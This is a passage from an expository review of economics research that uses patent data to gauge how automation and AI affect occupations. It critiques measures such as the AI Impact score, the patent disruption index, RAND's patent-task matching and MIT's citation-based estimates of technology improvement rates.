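- The result held when they compared firms from the same home country in the same year that sold to different foreign markets.
- In most versions, it remained significant when they compared it with 4,000 simulations that gave countries each other's wage histories at random.

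Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 provided a more direct test. They cut some benefits and loosened rules on temporary work, and low-skill labor costs there stopped rising. Hémous and colleagues studied non-German firms that sold to Germany. A firm with a weight of 0.1 on the German market increased its automation patenting between 2005 and 2010 by 27% less than a firm with no German market. Their wage estimates predicted a gap of about 31%. The gap narrowed after 2010, so the effect may have been temporary, or the recession may have distorted it.

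Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2024), in *Labor supply and automation innovation*, studied a change in the number of workers rather than in their wages. Around 2.5 million ethnic Germans moved to Germany from Eastern Europe between 1990 and 2006, and most took low-skilled jobs. From 1996, most West German states assigned the newcomers to regions by quota, so they could no longer choose places with plenty of factory work. Danzer and colleagues compared automation patents across 127 regions, identifying them with a classifier trained on Mann and Püttmann's labels.

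A 10% increase in a region's low-skilled workforce lowered the share of automation patents by about 3.3 percentage points, from an average of 27%. The number of other patents barely changed. The effect appeared only where workers were scarce, and it peaked in the fourth year and then faded. It came mainly from large manufacturers and from patents on production processes, which suggests firms were inventing for their own factories.

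### Whether outsiders' patents solve the problem

Reverse causation can bias estimates of how automation patents affect jobs in either direction. If expensive labor leads firms both to cut staff and to order machines, patents look more harmful than they are. They look more beneficial than they are if a booming region runs short of workers and rising wages prompt inventors to automate while employment is growing anyway.

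To address this problem, Liu and colleagues used earlier breakthroughs in other fields as an instrument. Mann and Püttmann instead predicted US companies' patents from those of foreigners, governments, and universities and public research institutes, which have weaker ties to the US labor market. With this method, their estimated effect on total employment fell from 0.44 to 0.36, which suggests the simple estimate was slightly too high.

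The approach has a serious weakness because foreign patents, the strongest of the three predictors, may themselves respond to US labor costs. Hémous and colleagues' results imply that foreign firms respond to labor costs in the markets where they sell, and a foreign company that files for a US patent presumably wants to sell in the United States. Foreign and US automation patents also have a correlation of about 0.9 across industries, which could mean that foreign and US firms follow the same scientific advances or that they respond to the same customers.

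University and government patents should be less prone to this problem, but there are far fewer of them. University patents added no clear predictive power once the others were included. A statistical test of whether the three groups gave consistent answers found no significant inconsistency for total or service employment, but it failed for manufacturing. Mann and Püttmann suspect that the local employment shares, not the patents, caused the failure. Even so, the manufacturing result deserves less confidence than the others. The 2017 draft reported a decline in manufacturing employment, but in the published version the decline was no longer distinguishable from zero.

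The problem matters less to someone who only wants a warning, since a patent prompted by high labor costs can still signal that firms will soon need fewer workers. It matters more when the reasons for inventing change. If past automation patents partly reflected the cost of low-skilled labor, their historical link to jobs may not apply to technology developed for other reasons.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that Mann and Püttmann's patents predate the recent rise of AI and that Hémous and colleagues' method covers only machinery. Hémous and colleagues leave open how much rising pay for skilled workers has encouraged the development of AI that does skilled work. *Automation-Induced Innovation Shift* provides some evidence that AI patenting also responds to firms' circumstances. It reports that companies with high exposure to robots moved their inventive work toward AI, especially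 if they generated a lot of data.

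## Matching AI patents to tasks with language models

Counts of automation patents by industry help explain what happened to a town or a factory, but they don't identify the occupations that AI might affect. To do that, researchers have gone back to comparing patents with O\*NET tasks, using language models where Webb used word pairs. In *The potential impact of AI innovations on US occupations*, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), all then at Nokia Bell Labs, built an AI Impact score that measures how many of an occupation's tasks closely resemble an AI patent.

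### How the AI Impact measure works

Septiandri and colleagues used an index of keywords and technology codes from the World Intellectual Property Organization to identify 74,875 AI patents that the USPTO granted between 2015 and 2022. They kept the 24,758 patents in the index's core AI class, to remove those only loosely related to AI. Their job data were 17,879 task descriptions for 759 occupations, from the May 2022 release of O\*NET.

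Septiandri and colleagues used a language model called Sentence-T5 to turn each patent's title and abstract into one embedding and each task into another. Kogan and colleagues had averaged the embeddings of separate words, which ignores word order. Septiandri and colleagues point out that averaging gives "data entry and analysis" and "analysis of entry data" almost the same embedding, although they describe different tasks.

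The score takes three steps:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity between a task and every patent, and keep only the highest value.
2. Rank all tasks by their highest value, and label the top 10% as affected by AI.
3. Divide the number of affected tasks in an occupation by its total number of tasks.

Cardiovascular technologists, who test patients' hearts and blood vessels, have 25 tasks. Sixteen of them are in the top 10%, so the occupation scores 16/25, or 0.64.

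Septiandri and colleagues kept only the best match because nearly all of the 24,758 patents are unrelated to any given task, so an average would hide the few that are relevant. The drawback is that a task one inventor once addressed counts as much as one that hundreds of companies are trying to automate. Webb's score, by contrast, rises with the share of patents that resemble a task.

The measure also gives every task equal weight, although O\*NET publishes importance ratings. The median occupation has 20 tasks, so one more or one fewer affected task changes a typical score by 0.05. Technologists who run magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners rank fifth, with 12 affected tasks out of 23. If two of those matches were wrong, the technologists would drop to twelfth.

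### The most and least affected occupations

| Rank | Most affected | Affected tasks | Score | Least affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cardiovascular technologists | 16 of 25 | 0.64 | Pile driver operators |
| 2 | Sound engineering technicians | 8 of 14 | 0.57 | Dredge operators |
| 3 | Nuclear medicine technologists | 9 of 17 | 0.53 | Aircraft cargo handling supervisors |
| 4 | Air traffic controllers | 12 of 23 | 0.52 | Graders and sorters of farm products |
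| 5 | MRI technologists | 12 of 23 | 0.52 | Insurance underwriters |
| 6 | Electro-mechanical technologists | 18 of 35 | 0.51 | Floor sanders and finishers |
| 7 | Orthodontists | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | Rebar workers |
| 8 | Power distributors and dispatchers | 7 of 15 | 0.47 | Farm labor contractors |
| 9 | Neurologists | 11 of 24 | 0.46 | Administrative services managers |
| 10 | Industrial truck and tractor operators | 5 of 11 | 0.45 | Rock splitters |

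As in Webb's forecast, many of the most affected occupations involve working with images, signals or instrument readings. Scores were highest for jobs that require an associate or bachelor's degree, and low for manual jobs and for management, which depends on dealing with people.

Some of the low scores are hard to believe. Underwriters and proofreaders are among the 20 least affected occupations, though underwriters spend their days assessing documents and data. When Kogan and colleagues asked GPT-4 a similar question, underwriters ranked among the occupations most exposed to AI as an aid. A preprint of the same study, *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2023), also reported results for patents from 2010 to 2022. In that version, paralegals and telemarketers were among the 20 least affected.

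The choice of patents probably explains much of this. According to the preprint, 10,904 of the core patents contained the phrase "machine learning" and 9,364 contained "neural network", but only 917 contained "natural language processing". Septiandri and colleagues acknowledged that their patents did not capture large language models.

They expected AI's effect on jobs to be limited, partly because the most affected industries were short of workers. The evidence for this is weak. Across all industries, the correlation between AI Impact and job vacancy rates in 2022 was 0.28, which is not statistically significant. It rose to 0.58 after they removed accommodation and food services as an outlier. This industry scored low on AI Impact, so removing it would have raised the correlation only if it had many vacancies. It was therefore a counterexample to the claim that AI is reaching the industries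 where workers are scarce.

### What a relative cutoff can show

The 10% cutoff is relative, like Liu and colleagues' 5% cutoff. It always labels about 1,790 of the 17,879 tasks as affected, so no occupation's score would change if AI improved enough to raise every task's best similarity score by 0.05.

A score of 0.64 therefore means that 64% of a cardiovascular technologist's tasks are among the 10% of all tasks that most resemble an AI patent, not that AI can do 64% of the job. Like Muro and colleagues' standardized scores, these scores can only be used to rank occupations.

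Septiandri and colleagues chose the 10% cutoff for a reason that had little to do with accuracy. They rejected 5% as too strict because it would have left 55% of occupations with no affected tasks. A cutoff that leaves many occupations at zero makes them harder to rank, but it could still be correct.

Two of the researchers also judged whether the patent was relevant to the task in 100 randomly chosen pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that they interpreted "relevant" in much the same way, but kappa does not measure how many of the 100 pairs they judged relevant, which readers need to know.

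Septiandri and colleagues consider it an advantage that the score changes with new inventions, and they counted the newly affected tasks in each year. But as the pool of patents grows, a task's best match can only improve or stay the same, even if the new patents are no more relevant than the old ones. Some tasks would therefore cross a fixed cutoff simply because inventors had filed more patents.

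Using a single cutoff for all tasks is also a problem because vaguely worded tasks, such as analyzing data, moderately resemble many patents, while specific tasks resemble few. A specific task's best match may therefore be more informative than a vague task's, even if its score is lower. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026), which links tasks to other tasks instead of patents, addresses this by standardizing the similarity scores separately for each task.

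Suppose a vague task has an average similarity of 0.75 to all patents and its best match scores 0.83, while a specific task averages 0.60 and its best match scores 0.79. Both have a standard deviation of 0.03. A cutoff of 0.80 for both tasks would accept only the vague task's match. But that match is 2.7 standard deviations above its task's average (0.08/0.03), while the specific task's is 6.3 above (0.19/0.03). *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* accepts a link on similarity alone only if it is more than seven standard deviations above the task's average, so it would reject both.

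### Wrong matches with high scores

Septiandri and colleagues published a number of matched pairs, which give a better idea of the errors than the kappa does.

| Task | Best-matching patent | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation therapists: administer prescribed doses of radiation | Radiotherapy treatment planning | 0.833 |
| Mental health counselors: develop and implement treatment plans | Radiotherapy treatment planning | 0.808 |
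| Addiction counselors: develop client treatment plans | Radiotherapy treatment planning | 0.802 |
| Social workers: interview clients to determine what services they need | Custom-fitting services to consumer requirements | 0.801 |
| Machine tool operators: change machine programs and enter new specifications | Registering configuration changes to a network in a blockchain ledger | 0.837 |

The first match is reasonable, but the others are not. Software that plans radiation doses does not help an addiction counselor. The texts scored as similar because both mention treatment plans. Septiandri and colleagues presented the match to counselors as a strength of the method, since it had found one patent that applied to several occupations.

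Changing the cutoff would not solve this problem, because right and wrong matches have overlapping scores. A cutoff of 0.835 would remove the good match for radiation therapists and keep the blockchain patent for machine tool operators.

Septiandri and colleagues offered two comparisons with Webb's method as evidence that theirs is more accurate. The first concerned elevator installers, which Webb had recognized as a false positive in his scores for robots. Their measure counted only one of the occupation's 20 tasks as affected. But they used patents on AI, not robots, so the comparison does not show which method matches texts better.

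The second was a set of farm technology tasks that Webb had scored zero. Sentence-T5 found a patent for each of them, which Septiandri and colleagues took as proof that Webb had missed real matches. It matched the task of installing and maintaining sensors to a patent for checking a vehicle's satellite location data against its other sensors, an invention that does not install or maintain anything. Every task also has a best match by definition, so finding one is not evidence that Webb missed a real match.

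Historical evidence matters because a measure with many wrong matches could still be useful if the errors averaged out. Septiandri and colleagues repeated Webb's test on robots and software, comparing occupations at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure from 1980 to 2010. They reported declines of 9% in employment and 4% in wages for robots, and 10% and 7% for software.

The employment result for robots depends heavily on the statistical controls. In the preprint's tables, employment in exposed occupations rose 18% relative to others before the researchers controlled for education and wages. Controlling for education turned the gain into a loss of about 6%, which was not statistically significant, and the loss reached 9% only after they also controlled for wages. These controls are sensible, because less educated workers were losing ground for other reasons. But an estimate that changes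 sign with the controls is much weaker support than the 9% figure alone suggests. For software, every version showed an employment loss, ranging from 3% to 10%.

Septiandri and colleagues also argued that Webb's wrong matches led him to overestimate the declines. This is plausible for robots, where he estimated wage declines of 8% to 14%. But for software, they estimated a wage decline of 7%, which is larger than his 2% to 6%.

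### Sorting AI patents by disruption

The AI Impact measure treats a minor improvement to a surgical robot the same as a new approach to machine learning. Kim, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, tried to separate the two using patent citations. They called an innovation "consolidating" if it improved existing technology and "disruptive" if it replaced existing technology.

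They used the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. If later inventors cite a patent without citing the older patents it was built on, the index treats it as a fresh start. If they cite it along with those older patents, the index treats it as one more step on an existing path. The formula is:

*D* = (*nᵢ* − *nⱼ*) / (*nᵢ* + *nⱼ* + *nₖ*)

Here *nᵢ* is the number of later patents that cite the patent but none of its references, *nⱼ* is the number that cite both, and *nₖ* is the number that cite only the references. The result ranges from −1 (fully consolidating) to 1 (fully disruptive).

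Suppose a patent cites two older ones. Later, six patents cite only the new patent, two cite it along with one of the older ones, and twelve cite the older ones without it. Then *D* = (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 12) = 0.2. If two patents cited only the new one and six cited it along with one of the older ones, *D* would be −0.2.

Kim and colleagues calculated the disruption index from the citations of 6.7 million US patents. They dropped AI patents with fewer than three citations, which left 3,237. They labeled the top quarter on the index as disruptive and the bottom quarter as consolidating. Then they matched patents to tasks using the same method as Septiandri and colleagues, including the 90th-percentile cutoff, and gave each affected task the label of its best-matching patent.

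This produced 397 tasks matched to disruptive patents, 536 matched to consolidating patents, and 17,548 matched to neither. The matched tasks make up about 5% of the total. The method makes a figure of about 5% almost inevitable, however much or little AI can do, because the cutoff accepts 10% of tasks and the two labels cover half of the patents.

Kim and colleagues also misdescribe the third group as a count of tasks that AI does not affect. About 1,850 of the 18,481 tasks in the three groups should pass a 10% cutoff, but only 933 have a label. The other 900 or so were presumably closest to patents in the middle half and ended up in the third group. The total of 18,481 also exceeds the 17,879 unique tasks in the data, perhaps because some task descriptions appear under more than one occupation.

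The 397 and the 536 are more useful to compare. Both labels cover the same number of patents, so the difference means that consolidating patents were more often the closest match to a task that passed the cutoff.

GPT-4o then classified 1,866 tasks, made up of the 933 labeled tasks and an equal number of others. It classified each task as mental or physical, predictable or unpredictable, and individual or collaborative. Kim and colleagues shuffled these classifications at random 500 times and measured how many standard deviations the real pattern was from the shuffled ones. A difference of more than about two standard deviations would rarely occur by chance.

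| Tasks matched to | Typical characteristics | Standard deviations from chance |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidating patents | Physical | 6.7 |
| Consolidating patents | Predictable | 6.6 |
| Consolidating patents | Individual | 4.8 |
| Disruptive patents | Mental | 3.8 |
| Disruptive patents | Individual | 1.8 |
| Disruptive patents | Unpredictable | 1.2 |

Consolidating AI patents clearly resemble physical, predictable work that people do alone. Disruptive patents resemble mental work, but the data do not support the claim that they mainly affect unpredictable work, because the result of 1.2 could easily be due to chance.

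The classifications are also uncertain. On 77 tasks that people also classified, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 79% of the time for collaboration, 73% for mental work and 66% for predictability. Random guessing between two equally common options would match half the time.

### Faults in the disruption score

The first problem for a forecaster is delay, which also affects Kogan and colleagues' breakthrough patents. The index depends on later citations, so Kim and colleagues excluded patents from 2020 to 2022, although their abstract gives the period as 2015 to 2022. The newest patents in their 2025 study were therefore from 2019.

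The cutoffs are also very close to zero. The five most-cited patents just inside the consolidating quarter scored between −0.003 and −0.004, and the five just inside the disruptive quarter scored between 0.026 and 0.035. For comparison, the Stanford patent behind Google's original search ranking scored 0.44, and a Columbia University patent on inserting DNA into cells scored 0.98. Many of the "disruptive" AI patents are therefore only slightly more disruptive than the average AI patent.

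Scores this small depend heavily on how often inventors cite the older patents. In the example above, suppose 192 later patents, instead of twelve, cite only the older ones. The same eight patents still cite the new one in the same way, but *D* drops from 0.2 to 4/200, or 0.02, which would move the new patent from the disruptive quarter to the unlabeled middle. A long reference list has a similar effect, because later patents are more likely to cite at least one of the references. The index therefore partly measures how popular the field is and how many references the patent's attorney included.

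Kim and colleagues read the ten patents near the cutoffs and concluded that the labels were correct. However, the five labeled consolidating all concerned surgical robots and belonged to one company, Cilag, so they are closer to one example than five. Among the patents labeled disruptive, Kim and colleagues described a Qualcomm patent on speech recognition as both disruptive and consolidating. They wrote that another, a drone patent, offered improvements "without completely revolutionizing existing technology", which is nearly their definition of consolidating.

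The surgical robots also suggest another explanation for the main result. The search terms for AI patents included "robot" and "control methods", which bring in many machinery patents. These patents resemble physical tasks, and they will score as consolidating if machinery makers tend to cite their own earlier patents. The link between consolidating AI and physical work may therefore reflect the difference between hardware and software.

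Most importantly, the index measures disruption to a line of patents, not to people's work. A robot that gets slightly cheaper each year would appear consolidating based on citations, but could displace thousands of workers once it costs less than they do. An invention that starts a new line of research might not affect any job for decades. Kim and colleagues note that they did not test whether the matched tasks led to job losses or changes in work.

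### RAND's matching with fixed cutoffs

RAND's 2023 study *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Force*, by Sytsma and Sousa, compared the titles of about 8 million US patents with nearly 18,000 O\*NET tasks. It used a version of Google's BERT language model trained on the text of more than 100 million patents. A patent counted as a match if its similarity to a task was at least 0.80, and the study repeated the analysis with a cutoff of 0.75. Fixed cutoffs like these avoid the problem of always labeling the same share of tasks. Adding patent abstracts made little difference.

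The matches vary in quality. The task of designing crystals for photonics, the technology of light, matched a patent on new optical materials with a score of 0.88. The task of delivering tickets, cards and money to bingo callers best matched a method of redeeming discount coupons with a camera phone, with a score of 0.77. The 0.80 cutoff removes this match but not partial ones. One task for materials scientists mentions dental fillings, dinner plates and telescope lenses, and three of its four best matches, all at 0.81, were patents on dental materials. Sytsma and Sousa note that the model links words that often appear together, regardless of how well the task and patent actually match.

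The choice of cutoff moderately affects the results. When Sytsma and Sousa ranked tasks by their number of matches, the rankings at cutoffs of 0.75 and 0.80 had a correlation of 0.83.

Sytsma and Sousa's occupation score is still relative, despite the fixed cutoff. For each task, they divided the year's matches by the total for all tasks and multiplied by the task's importance, then added up the results for each occupation. If the number of patents matched to every task doubled, no score would change. They found that up to 15% of workers were "highly exposed" to AI in 2019, meaning that their occupations scored at least one standard deviation above average. Like Muro and colleagues' 18%, this figure largely follows from the definition, since about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution lies more than one standard deviation above average.

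The study's strength is that it uses a USPTO dataset to separate AI into eight kinds, and many of the rankings are sensible. Captioners were the most exposed to both language processing and speech recognition, and interpreters and translators ranked third for speech recognition. Oddly, special education teachers in secondary schools ranked second for speech recognition.

Sytsma and Sousa also compared exposure with employment growth in 261 occupations from 1990 to 2019. An occupation one standard deviation more exposed to language processing patents grew by about 20 percentage points more. For speech recognition, the difference was 17 points. But the relationship reversed in occupations with a lot of routine work. Among occupations two standard deviations above average in routine work, more exposure to language processing went with growth about 16 points lower.

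The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation. Like Webb's historical test, it is also not a forecast, because the scores include patents granted up to 2019 and the task descriptions come from 2022.

Patents matched most often with tasks that workers perform between a few times a year and a few times a month, and less often with daily and hourly tasks. This affects all the studies that count tasks equally. For example, an occupation can have a high AI Impact score because of tasks that take up little of workers' time.

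### How much error the matches carry

None of these studies reports what share of its patent matches are correct. Researchers have measured this share for matches between job advertisements and O\*NET, and their results are a useful guide, although patents are probably harder to match because they describe inventions instead of work.

*Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) matched sentences from job advertisements with O\*NET tasks and checked a sample by hand. Only 7 of 165 matches (4%) were wrong above a similarity of 0.90, compared with 65 of 90 (72%) below it. Most of the scores that Septiandri and colleagues published are between 0.80 and 0.89. The two sets of scores come from different language models, so 0.85 may not mean the same thing in both, but the higher error rate below 0.90 shows how important it is to set the cutoff by checking matches instead of choosing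 a percentile.

Gnehm and Clematide, in *Mapping Work Task Descriptions from German Job Ads*, measured the accuracy of the single best match, the only one that the AI Impact measure uses. With a general-purpose sentence model, the best match was correct 33% of the time. After they trained the model further on job data, it was correct 70% of the time. Septiandri and colleagues used Sentence-T5 with its default settings, without training it on patents or tasks.

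A correct match also does not guarantee that AI can do the task. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compared tasks from job advertisements with 680 tasks for which people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It then correlated each task's similarity to its closest match with language models' ratings of how exposed the task was to AI. For most of the models, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.27, so similarity explained only about 5% to 7% of the variation in the ratings.

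The most direct evidence about patents comes from *Measuring Task-Level Technological Exposure* (Mouton, 2026). Mouton fine-tuned a small open-source language model to match patent abstracts with O\*NET tasks and checked it against a large general-purpose AI model. The matches were roughly five times as accurate as those from conventional word embeddings. The improvement depended on both the fine-tuning and a rule-based threshold for accepting a match.

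If accuracy means the share of matches that are correct, a fivefold improvement is possible only if the word embeddings were right at most 20% of the time, since no method can exceed 100%. If the improvement instead means a fivefold drop in errors, the word embeddings could have been much more accurate, for example if the error rate fell from 50% to 10%.

The comparison applies most directly to Kogan and colleagues and to Autor and colleagues, who used word embeddings. It does not measure the errors of Sentence-T5 or the BERT model that RAND used, both of which process whole sentences. Gnehm and Clematide's 33% suggests that such models also make many mistakes without fine-tuning. Mouton's benchmark is also an AI model, so the test would miss any mistakes that the fine-tuned model learned from it.

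If the errors are random, averages over many occupations can still reveal a real effect. But errors on this scale can make a single occupation's rank misleading, since a handful of wrong matches is enough to move it far up or down the list.

A better procedure is to use embeddings only to find candidates and then have a stronger model assess each pair. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* does this to link tasks to each other. It selects candidates with an embedding similarity of at least 0.50, then uses the language model GPT-4.1 Mini to classify how each one relates to the original task. For patents, the classification step could distinguish a patent on radiotherapy planning from an addiction counselor's task of planning treatment. It could also record whether an invention does the task or only helps with it.

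## Predicting how fast a technology improves from its citation network

Matching patents to tasks gives some idea of what a technology could do, but not of when it will be good or cheap enough for firms to use, which depends on how fast it improves. Liu and colleagues assumed a rate for AI based on the past price of computers. Christopher Magee and other engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have tried to estimate improvement rates from patent citations. They started with 28 technologies in 2015 and had extended the method to almost the whole US patent system by 2020.

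### From an improvement rate to a doubling time

The method assumes that performance grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals:

*Q*(*t*) = *Q*₀ × e^(*kt*)

*Q*₀ is the starting performance, *t* is the number of years and *k* is the improvement rate. Performance means whatever matters to buyers, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. To measure *k*, the researchers plot record-breaking results on a logarithmic scale and take the slope of the line.

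At a rate of 12.5% a year, performance doubles in ln 2/0.125, or about 5.5 years. If the 12.5% were instead compounded once a year, doubling would take ln 2/ln 1.125, or about 5.9 years. The two readings nearly agree at low rates but not at high ones. At 200%, yearly compounding would triple performance in a year, while the group's formula multiplies it by 7.4.

| Improvement rate *k* | Performance after one year | Doubling time | Time to close a fourfold gap |
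|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | × 1.02 | 35 years | 69 years |
| 12.5% | × 1.13 | 5.5 years | 11 years |
| 42% | × 1.52 | 20 months | 3.3 years |
| 100% | × 2.7 | 8 months | 17 months |
| 200% | × 7.4 | 4 months | 8 months |

The last column matters most for jobs. Suppose a machine costs four times as much as a worker for the same task, wages stay constant, and all improvement goes into making the machine cheaper. If the technology improves by 12.5% a year, the machine would match the worker's cost after 11 years, which gives people time to retrain or retire. At 200% a year, it would take eight months.

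### Which patent measures go with fast improvement

*Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) compares the measured improvement rates of 28 technology domains with ten features of each domain's patents. A domain is a set of inventions that serve the same function using the same scientific principles, so LEDs and incandescent bulbs, which produce light in different ways, belong to separate domains.

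They found a domain's patents by taking those that fall in both a US patent class and a matching international class, since the US patent office labeled each patent under both systems. Milling machine patents, for instance, are those in both US class 409 and international class B23C. Requiring both labels removes many patents that one system alone would have included by mistake.

| Feature of the domain's patents | Correlation with improvement rate |
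|---|---|
| Average citations received within three years | 0.76 |
| Average publication date of the patents they cite | 0.72 |
| Average age of the patents they cite | −0.59 |
| Average publication year | 0.54 |
| Average citations received in total | 0.48 |
| Number of patents | 0.33 (not significant) |
| Share of citations that go to scientific and other non-patent literature | 0.20 (not significant) |

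Fast-improving domains had recent patents that drew on recent work and that other inventors soon cited. The number of patents was a poor guide to the rate of improvement. By this evidence, a surge in AI patents shows that companies are investing in the technology but is a poor guide to how fast it is getting better. Benson and Magee suggested that every field can draw on the same growing stock of inventions and science, and that fields differ mainly in how well they can turn it into better products.

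Their best model used two of the features. With the coefficients that Benson and Magee (2016), in *Correction*, later published, it reads:

*k* = 0.141 × (citations within three years) + 0.0155 × (average publication year) − 31.197

The average domain's patents received 2.96 citations within three years and had an average publication year of 2000.7. The formula gives 0.417 + 31.011 − 31.197 = 0.23, or 23% a year, which equals the average measured rate. The correction was necessary because the original article had rounded the coefficient for the year to 0.02, which would have given a rate of more than 900%.

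A worse problem for forecasting is that the formula adds 1.55 percentage points to the predicted rate for each later year, whatever the invention. A set of patents with an average date of 2023 would have a predicted rate about 35 percentage points higher than an otherwise identical set with an average date of 2000.7. Citation counts also drift as patenting habits change, so the formula cannot safely be applied to new patents.

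### Centrality in the citation network

In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) looked for a measure that would not drift in this way and chose centrality, which reflects how often a patent lies on the citation paths between other patents. Suppose a patent builds on three older ones and four later ones build on it, directly or through patents in between. It then lies between 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of patents. A patent with many citations but few connections beyond them would score lower.

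Raw centrality favors older patents and crowded fields, so Triulzi and colleagues compared each patent's centrality with what chance would produce. They shuffled the citation network 1,000 times by swapping pairs of citations. If patent A cites B and patent C cites D, a swap makes A cite D and C cite B. They allowed a swap only if A and C were from the same year, B and D were from the same year, and the technology classes matched. Each patent therefore kept the same number of citations, the same citation ages, and the same share of citations within its own class.

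Suppose the patent with 12 pairs averages 8 in the shuffled networks, with a standard deviation of 2. It is then two standard deviations more central than chance. The last step ranks this result against those of all patents granted in the same year, so a score of 0.90 means that the patent is more central, relative to chance, than 90% of them. Because the scores are percentile ranks, they average 0.5 in every year. Examiners add some of the citations, though, so a path through the network does not always mean that one inventor learned from another.

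A domain's centrality is the average over its patents. The researchers then fitted a line between centrality and the logarithm of the measured improvement rate for 30 technologies, the original 28 plus permanent magnets and hybrid corn. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used this version:

*k* = *c* × e^(6.217*X* − 4.974)

*X* is the domain's average centrality, and *c* corrects for converting back from logarithms. Judging by the scatter of the 30 technologies, *c* is about 1.2. The predicted rate is then about 19% a year for a domain with an average centrality of 0.5, about 35% for 0.6, and about 65% for 0.7. Because the formula is exponential, a small error in centrality produces a large error in the predicted rate for the fastest technologies.

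Triulzi and colleagues used the centrality of the patents that a domain cites, which a forecaster can calculate as soon as the new patents are granted. Singh and colleagues used the centrality of the domain's own patents three years after grant, which is simpler but delays the estimate. Adjusting for age generally helps with this delay. Mariani, Medo and Lafond (2018), in *Early identification of important patents through network centrality*, found that an age-adjusted measure identifies significant patents earlier than citation counts do, but that patents gather citations much more slowly than scientific papers.

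### What the backcasting test showed

*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) describes the backcasting test that the researchers used to choose among the possible predictors. They picked 15 of the 30 technologies at random, fitted a line between one patent measure and the improvement rates, and used it to predict the rates of the other 15. They repeated this with many random splits and for every year up to 2015, each time averaging the measure over only the patents granted by that year. Two versions of centrality gave the most accurate predictions, and their accuracy depended least on the year and on which technologies were used to fit the line.

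Triulzi and colleagues report that centrality accounts for 64% of the variance in the logarithm of the improvement rate. This figure probably describes the line fitted to all 30 technologies, not the accuracy on the held-out half, since fitting the published data for all 30 gives 63%. The two-variable model of 2015 also explained 64% of the variance, but in the raw rates of 28 technologies.

The test is stronger than most of those behind patent-based forecasts of jobs, because the predictions were for technologies left out of the fitting. But it does not test forecasts over time, because the researchers used a single measured rate for each technology in every test year. They calculated that rate from the technology's record-breaking results, using only those after 1976 if the series was long enough. A prediction "from" 1995 was therefore checked partly against progress that had already happened,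 and the lines were fitted to rates that nobody could have fully measured in 1995. A technology that suddenly sped up would not have counted as a failure.

Even with all 30 technologies included in the fit, nine of the individual estimates are wrong by more than a factor of two.

| Technology | Measured rate | Rate estimated from patents |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | 36% | 44% |
| Optical telecommunication | 65% | 38% |
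| Genome sequencing | 29% | 12% |
| Solar panels | 10% | 16% |
| Permanent magnets | 5% | 18% |
| Hybrid corn | 1% | 5% |
| Electronic computation | 33% | 102% |

Some of the errors may come from noise in the measured rates, since fuel cells have only five data points and genome sequencing seven. Benson and Magee estimated that because of such noise, even a perfect theory would explain only 80% to 84% of the variance in their data. But the patent method also overestimated the rate for electronic computation threefold, and that technology, the closest to AI in the list, has 19 data points.

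### Rates for 1,757 technologies

Singh and colleagues applied the method to about 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and mid-2015. They paired every US patent class with every international class, which gave almost 284,000 pairs, instead of starting with a technology and looking for its patents. For each pair, they collected the patents that belonged to both classes.

They kept an overlap only if it was larger than chance would produce. For example, 9,282 patents were in the US class for image projectors and 5,147 in the international class for electrical switchboards. If the two labels were unrelated, about 9 patents (9,282 × 5,147/5,083,263) would be expected in both classes. Only 2 were, so they discarded that overlap. Engines, by contrast, had an overlap of 20,575. They assigned any patent that fell into several overlaps to the largest one, then dropped overlaps with fewer than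 100 patents. This left 1,757 domains, which contain 97% of the patents.

Most technologies improve slowly. The average rate was 19%, but over 60% of the domains were below 12.5%, and only 201 were faster than integrated circuits, for which the team used a rate of 36.5%. The 20 fastest domains were all related to software, and the slowest included candles, tool handles and hammocks. Again, the number of patents in a domain explained only about 2% of the differences in improvement rate.

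The published version appeared in 2021 with somewhat different numbers, which MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports.

| | 2020 preprint | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest domain | Mechanical skin treatment, 1.9% | Mechanical skin treatment, 2% |
| Fastest domain | Network management, 228.8% | Dynamic information exchange, 216% |
| Domains improving by less than 25% a year | 82.7% | More than 80% |

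The overall pattern stayed the same between versions, but the top of the ranking changed. Dynamic information exchange had been second in the preprint, at 213.9%, and network management must have dropped by at least 12 points. MIT News also gives two rates for Moore's law, the benchmark for chips, with 36.5% in a caption and 42% in a quotation from Magee.

The highest predicted rates are the least trustworthy. None of the 30 technologies used to fit the line was software, and Singh and colleagues note that researchers have rarely measured software's performance over long periods. The most central of the 30 was electronic computation, with an average centrality of 0.76, for which the formula predicts about 96% a year. All higher predictions, including those for ten of the 50 largest domains, extrapolate beyond the data. The fastest measured rate among the 30 was 65% a year.

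A high rate of improvement also doesn't show by itself how a technology will affect jobs. Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021), which quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article on the study, gives a predicted rate of 18.5% for robotics, just below the average. Yet Webb found larger declines in occupations exposed to robots than in those exposed to software. A technology that improves at an ordinary pace can still displace many workers if it does their main tasks and already costs about as much as they do.

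### The domains nearest to machine learning

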